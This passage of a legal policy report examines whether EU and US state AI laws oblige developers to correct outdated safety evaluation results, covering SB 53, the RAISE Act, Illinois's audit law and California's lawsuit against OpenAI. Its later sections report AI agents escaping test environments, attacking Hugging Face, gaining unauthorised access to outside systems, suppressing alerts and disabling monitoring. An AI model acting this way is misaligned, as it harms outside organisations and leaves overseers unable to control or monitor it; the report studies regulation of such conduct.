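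A provider that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with the Act and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It isn't bound by the six-month or five-day rules, but it may struggle to defend something much weaker. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters another way. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers before the regulator, so this view is informed but comes from the industry's side.

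### The Commission's powers

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

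The AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. It can use outside evaluators and demand access to the model, including its source code. Only this power would let the Commission check a disclosed result directly.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, which should include updating stale documentation. The Commission can ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

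Under Article 101, a provider that ignores an information request, blocks an evaluation or fails to carry out a corrective measure risks a fine, as does one that breaches its main duties. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with annual turnover above €500 million. (Later sections discuss whether fines deter and a fine the Commission imposed on Facebook for misleading it about WhatsApp.)

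The penalty for misleading answers may be EU law's strongest rule on the accuracy of evaluation results. Suppose the AI Office asks how a model performed on a hacking test, and the provider sends its July score although a September rerun gave a much worse one. The July score is accurate for the July test, but the answer is incomplete and probably misleading. The Commission could fine the provider without proving that the model was dangerous or that the provider had broken the Code. But the rule applies only when the Commission asks for information. Article 91 doesn't oblige a provider to revise an answer that was accurate when given, so the Commission would have to ask again.

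### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee who knows that a rerun of a safety evaluation went badly can now tell the regulator in confidence.

Mätzler dates the first information requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*,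 though Mondaq says more than 30 did.

The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. As publicly described, they did not cover whether companies had kept their Model Reports up to date. The monitoring questions come closest, because a company would usually learn from monitoring that a result no longer holds. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations, which she said need expertise and enough time.

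By October, attention had moved to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not verified this.

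Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing if the agent escapes. Even if the lawyers are right, the incidents could require updates to reports on models already on sale. The Code's grounds for an update include an incident with a similar model, and companies often sell models similar to the ones they are testing.

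The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a Commission spokesperson added that the questions covered both changes to the companies' risk assessments and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

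The Commission's question about risk assessments is the closest it is known to have come to enforcing the duty to update. If a company revised its assessment because an incident undermined its earlier reasoning, it should have sent the AI Office a new Model Report. If it didn't revise the assessment, it will need to explain why the incident made no difference.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, even the Code's strict deadlines for reporting incidents can fail, because they start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. But the Code also requires signatories to look for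 incidents, including in media reports, so a company that missed a widely reported case would have a weak excuse.

Euronews had described the Commission as investigating, but Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information.

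To go further, the Commission would have to check companies' claims itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Staffing may limit how much it can use them. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, while the Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

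## Do American state laws require updates?

If a published safety result proves wrong but the model hasn't changed, no American state law plainly requires the developer to revise the result. California, New York and Illinois require a report when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model. Whether the developer must correct an error after that depends on what it promised in its own safety framework and on how a court would read a ban on false statements. New York's regulator could require corrections through a new regulation.

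### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The duties to report test results apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

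The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

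Many published results have little to do with the subject of these laws. For instance, SB 53 probably would not have covered OpenAI's correction of Astra's HealthBench scores, however large the error was. Scores for hacking or virology are much closer to the law's subject.

### The reporting duties, clause by clause

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

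SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so it largely determines for itself when it must publish an update. A developer that releases a retrained model three weeks before publishing the new model card would violate SB 53 if the change was substantial. But better elicitation can reveal dangerous abilities, and a new tool can add them, while the model stays the same. The clause on substantial modification wouldn't clearly cover either case.

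Under a separate rule, the developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. If a developer raised its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, readers would learn the new threshold and the reason for it, but not necessarily which older models had changed category as a result.

A large developer must also comply with its framework, and California can fine it for failing to, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. If a framework committed a developer to correcting published results within ten days, the state could penalise it for taking twenty. However, SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that promise, and they can withdraw it by publishing a revised framework with a justification. Because breaking a promise can lead to a fine, a cautious legal department would promise as little as possible.

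OpenAI's promise to revise its Model Reports covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, but it appears in a framework that OpenAI also uses to comply with Californian law. California's Attorney General could therefore argue that OpenAI must keep the promise for any frontier model that it sells in both the EU and California. OpenAI could answer that the European provisions aren't part of its Californian framework. The statute seems to favour the state, because it defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

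SB 53's only regular reporting duty concerns the developer's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. If a company reran a sabotage test on a model it uses internally, the next summary should include the new result. The public wouldn't see it, because these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The clause also mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but this may mean updates to the schedule rather than to the risk summaries.

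Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A faulty test result doesn't count as an incident, and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if someone is hurt. According to a late California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

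A developer that learns more after filing an incident report "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. If it identifies the wrong cause in good faith and discovers the right one a month later, it can leave the first report uncorrected. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must update their incident reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

| SB 53 duty | What starts it | Does it cover an error found later in a published result? |
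|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | No, if the model is unchanged |
| Publication of framework changes | A material change to the framework | No |
| Compliance with the framework | Whatever the framework specifies | Only if the developer promised it |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only if it affects an assessment of internal use |
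| Incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | No |
| Ban on false statements | Making a statement | Open to argument |

### Is leaving a false result online "making" a false statement?

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to "make a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a letter to a regulator, because it isn't limited to formal reports. The law exempts any statement that "was made in good faith" and was reasonable in the situation.

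Suppose a developer reports in January that a model failed a hacking test. In March, its engineers find that a broken script had marked successes as failures. The January statement was false from the start, but the developer made it in good faith, so the exception protects the developer if it had checked the script with reasonable care. Does the developer break the law in April by leaving the report on its website?

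The argument against a duty to update starts with the verb "make". A company makes a statement when it publishes it, and leaving that statement uncorrected later does not make a new one. The good-faith exception is written in the past tense, which suggests that a court should judge good faith at the time of publication. The legislature also addressed later events elsewhere in the same law. It set a deadline for publishing framework changes, and it allowed, but did not require, developers to amend an incident report when they learn more. Since the law does not require corrections even to incident reports, a court may hesitate to find an unstated duty to correct test results.

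Defamation law offers some support for this view. American courts generally treat a web page as published once, when it first goes up, not each time someone reads it. But that rule mainly determines how long people have to sue, and it doesn't establish that a company may knowingly keep a false safety claim on its site.

On the other reading, a system card is more like a label on a product still for sale than a speech. The developer controls the page and directs customers to it, so every new customer receives the claim from a company that now knows it is false. The legislature said that courts should construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and in its findings it called for "timely and accurate information". If keeping the page up counts as making the statement, the developer loses the good-faith exception soon after its engineers confirm the error.

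Under this reading, monitoring every document a developer had ever published would be less of a burden than it sounds. The duty would start only when the developer knew, or perhaps should have known, of the error, and a dated note at the top of the old card would stop it from misleading anyone. The statutory text is a harder problem for this reading, because the legislature could easily have said so if it had wanted to penalise a failure to correct.

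The first reading therefore seems more likely to succeed if the developer does nothing. But developers rarely stay silent for long. If the company repeats the January score in a sales presentation, or uses it as the baseline in the next model's system card, it makes a new statement that it knows is false. An edit that leaves the false score in place but presents the page as current might also count as a new statement. In practice, the ban could therefore force a correction within months, even though it sets no deadline.

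Neither reading creates much of a duty to update, because an old score is still an accurate record of its test even if someone later gets a higher score with better prompts. But the card could become misleading if it said the model "cannot" carry out a serious cyberattack. A developer can avoid most of this risk by dating its claims and describing the test conditions.

California can also penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. The Attorney General could argue that a report based on a broken script was never compliant, because it doesn't summarise "the results" of the assessment as the law requires. The developer would reply that it accurately reported the results it had at the time. For an honest mistake, the developer is probably right. Otherwise developers would risk fines for bugs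 that nobody could reasonably have found, and the good-faith exception would give them much less protection.

### What a breach costs

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For any company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, counting affiliates. The EU's maximum is 3% or more. The statute doesn't specify whether a false result that stays online for a year is one violation or many.

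The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lied about a catastrophic risk would break SB 53 but owe no civil penalty under it. But SB 53 leaves duties under other statutes intact, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### New York's power to add a duty

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version closely tracks SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

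The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the amendments, which contain the same rules on transparency reports, framework changes and false statements, and the same good-faith exception. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but amended reports are again optional. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

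The main difference for evaluation results is New York's rule-making power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will implement the Act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would make AI safer or more transparent. The Act mentions information after critical safety incidents as one example, but the office isn't limited to that. The office could plausibly require developers to correct a material error in a transparency report within a fixed number of days. Such a rule would cover transparency reports, so it wouldn't contradict the legislature's choice to leave amended incident reports optional, though a developer might cite that choice to object to the rule.

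New York already has an express duty to correct, though for much less important information. Large developers must file a statement giving their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the statement. No equivalent rule covers a wrong test result, such as a hacking score. The office can decide what else the statement must contain, so it might try to add test results, but an ordinary regulation would be a safer way to cover them.

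### Finding errors through audits

Illinois has adopted the strongest way to detect a wrong result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and any other materials it reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment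 depend on the findings.

The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it must also send to the state. A good auditor could find the broken script from the earlier example by comparing the scores in a system card with the test records. The developer could hardly claim good faith if it repeated the score after that.

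The law doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests, so an audit could confirm that a developer followed its procedures and copied a score accurately even if the test was badly designed. The developer can also ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Those limits may protect secrets, but they make it harder to check thousands of test records. An annual audit is also slow for companies that replace their leading model every few months.

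Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. Outsiders could then track changes automatically instead of comparing saved copies of web pages, as Forlini did with the Astra announcement. But these provisions don't require developers to keep old versions online, and amending incident reports is optional in Illinois too.

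According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow. California dropped that requirement, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom instead signed two laws about the auditors.

The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers don't have to hire one. They have some reason to volunteer, because a court hearing a later lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider the fact that an audit took place, though that fact won't decide the case. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that makes a material misrepresentation in an audit report,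 so SB 813 does more to enforce accuracy by auditors than by developers.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) describes a July 2025 version that also let members of the public report misconduct by auditors. A registry may make audits more trustworthy, but auditors still can't find errors in records that nobody has asked them to examine.

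| Law | Duty to revise an old result | Way to detect a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | None stated | Whistleblower reports |
| RAISE Act, New York | None stated, but the regulator can add reporting rules | No audit or whistleblower clause |
| SB 315, Illinois | None stated | Annual audit from 2028, whistleblower reports |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | None | Voluntary audits by vetted or registered auditors |

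### Finding errors through employees

An employee may know about a faulty result months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many people who run safety evaluations. A developer must not stop them from reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists.

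The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. Because it is uncertain what counts as "making" a statement, an engineer who reports that the company has left a wrong hacking score online can't be sure that the company has broken the law. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that it has, and the second reading is probably plausible enough to support one. But an explicit duty to correct would be more helpful to an engineer deciding whether to risk a career.

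An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates on any investigation, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. So if an engineer reports a false result in January, the directors should know by the end of March. The company would then find it much harder to claim later that it repeated the result in good faith.

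This protection doesn't seem to cover outside evaluators because the law defines a covered person as an employee. If one of the METR researchers at Anthropic had found a false result, they would have had to rely on contract terms or other laws.

Illinois has similar whistleblower provisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general employment law.

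### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A company could argue that forcing it to publish or revise a risk assessment violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Its best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which X challenged a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

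A developer could say the same about catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are, and a statement that a model's risk is acceptable involves a good deal of judgement.

California would probably reply that test results are facts about a product. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* gives governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so the state doesn't dictate an opinion.

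The reply is stronger for a duty to correct a wrong score than for a duty to reconsider whether a model is acceptably safe. A corrected score is about as factual as a disclosure can be, especially when the developer chose to publish the original. A new judgment about safety is closer to the reports in *X Corp.* Lawmakers who want a duty that survives a challenge should therefore start by requiring developers to correct wrong scores.

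Disclosure laws also face objections based on trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the law both compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final ruling on either argument.

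SB 53 is easier to defend on this point because it lets developers redact trade secrets, as long as they describe and justify the redaction where they safely can and keep the full information for five years. A corrected score should rarely need redacting, since the developer has already published the wrong one. Explaining the error can be more sensitive, because a developer might have to reveal test questions to show exactly what went wrong. But it could name the type of error and its effect on the score without revealing them.

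### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York enacted the law soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different requirements in each state for the same model. The states can answer that an executive order doesn't cancel a state law by itself, and that the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a constitutional argument that persuades a court. Congress had passed no comparable law by July 2026, when WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)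 quoted Pritzker complaining that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act. The argument about different requirements is also fairly weak here, because the three states copied much of the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard.

The state laws differ in how much of their own requirements compliance with federal rules could replace. California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but only in place of their own incident rules, so developers would still have to publish transparency reports. Illinois would treat a developer as complying with its whole Act to the extent that the developer met a designated federal standard, provided that the standard required equivalent incident reports and outside audits. Those conditions don't mention publishing test results, so a developer in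 Illinois might be able to stop publishing them under a federal law that didn't require publication but was otherwise just as strict.

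## What has happened when developers were accused of missing or misleading disclosures?

As of late November 2026, no court is known to have decided whether an AI developer broke the law by omitting, misstating or failing to revise a safety result. The three main disputes all fall under California law. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the state has sued OpenAI over its assurances about safe testing, and four nonprofits have sued five developers at once. The accusations about disclosure mostly allege that OpenAI withheld information or made statements that were false from the start, not that its results went out of date.

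### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. The group argued that the release broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

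OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are required only for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

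Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project also disputed OpenAI's claim about autonomy because the company's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The objection about autonomy has some force, because OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies while it developed better tests. If a developer can leave out a safeguard whenever it fails to detect an ability, it benefits from having weak tests. But this is a criticism of the framework's design, as OpenAI reads it, and does not establish that OpenAI broke the framework.

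The system card may also have changed OpenAI's framework. If it narrowed the requirement, OpenAI had 30 days under SB 53 to publish that as a change to the framework, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. A court would have to compare the two texts to decide.

Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A watchdog that makes a detailed accusation may therefore never learn whether the state investigated it.

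### The missing risk tiers

The second accusation is simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine which safeguards the model needs.

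Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release and GPT-6 Astra. In September, the Midas Project accused the company of at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The system cards contained many results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. On this view, readers received much of the same information under different labels.

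That answer is reasonable for hacking but weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk. Astra's card did include relevant tests, such as the honeypot test, but a tier would have provided a judgement about the overall risk, which a score from one test does not.

OpenAI's legal position depends partly on whether it assigned the tiers privately. If it never assigned them, it broke a promise in its framework, and SB 53 penalises that. If it did assign them, it may have kept the promise, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. OpenAI could argue that the summary doesn't need to include tiers because the law doesn't prescribe a format. It would still have to show that it had publicly summarised its assessment of loss of control.

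OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation of SB 53, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over that summer's incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case, *People v. OpenAI*, as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

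The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that its testing created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* defines a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI misleadingly and repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from experimental models that it applies to released ones. In the weeks before the July attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The state makes these allegations on "information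 and belief", meaning it believes them to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. But much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a court can test a specific claim, such as that staff watched every run, while courts often treat a vague word like "robust" as a boast that no reasonable customer would rely on.

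Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's later publications against it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings could mean that OpenAI's earlier assurances were always false, or that they were true of older models and became false as new ones improved, and only the second possibility involves a duty to update.

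### The 80 events and the subpoenas

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of losing control, it is hard to tell from the number how serious the events were. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of them, since some of the law's incident categories apply only if someone is hurt.

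California says it asked OpenAI for details and didn't get them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September. IBTimes UK dates a subpoena to October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so both dates may be right. OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents, according to passages quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state calls this response obstruction.

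In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. He said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour since the July attack. He told the Associated Press that the effort included publishing detailed technical and independent reports. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

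Daily Sabah's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' hacking incidents* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests. That is relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge of misleading the public, because a company can share a common problem and still misdescribe how well it controls it. OpenAI's reports on the July attack may also be thorough without answering the state's questions about the other events.

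The industry's record on prompt disclosure gives the state some support. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The framework is voluntary, but it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

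OpenAI's first public account of the July attack shows why early statements about incidents may need revision. The company called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, the state says OpenAI models had already obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A reader in July would probably have assumed that nothing similar had happened before, though "unprecedented" could still be accurate because the July attack involved hundreds of agents working together. If OpenAI learned of the June incident after making its original statement, it needed at least to supplement that statement.

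No court has ruled on either of the state's claims. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". There is no report of a further court filing.

### Why the Unfair Competition Law matters

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The accounts by Reuters, the Associated Press and CBS News don't cite SB 53 either. The state could still rely on SB 53 without making it a separate claim, because breaching another statute can be an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit this approach if those policies are part of its safety framework. Daily Sabah, however, describes the unfair-competition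 claim as resting on a breach of OpenAI's duty of care, which the state could argue without SB 53.

The older law covers a good deal that SB 53 may not:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | Any business statement likely to deceive the public |
| Reasonable mistakes made in good faith | Exempt | No general exemption |
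| Unsafe testing | Only if it breaches the framework or another SB 53 duty | Yes, if it is unfair or unlawful |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, for the penalty | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, in cases by public prosecutors |

The Unfair Competition Law's lack of a good-faith exemption matters most when a developer reports wrong test results. If a broken script hides a model's successes on a hacking test, SB 53 protects a developer that took reasonable care. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that the developer's statement about the results was likely to deceive people, not that the developer knew it was false.

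The law could also support something close to a duty to update. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), which concerned a related consumer statute, a California appeals court held that an omission is deceptive only if it contradicts something the company had said or concerns a fact it was obliged to disclose. If a developer says in January that its test environment is secure, learns in June that agents have escaped from it, and still has the January claim on its website in July, its silence about the escape contradicts what it is telling customers. A court could find that deceptive without deciding whether the company "made" a new statement, the question that causes difficulty under SB 53. This is an argument by analogy, though, and no court is known to have applied it to AI safety results.

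OpenAI might answer that its posts about safety contribute to a public debate and are not advertising, so the First Amendment gives them more protection. Nike made a similar argument after an activist accused it of misdescribing conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's letters and press releases counted as commercial speech, because the company was describing its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and the parties settled. Nike's statements about its factories seem comparable to a developer's description of its own test environment, but not to a prediction about the future of AI.

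The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, which looks small beside SB 53's penalties, but the total would depend on how a court counts violations. Counting each of the 80 events once for each defendant would give $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count misleading communications. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had sent out so many brochures and other materials. A safety claim on a popular website could also reach a very large number of people, though it is unsettled how a court would count the violations.

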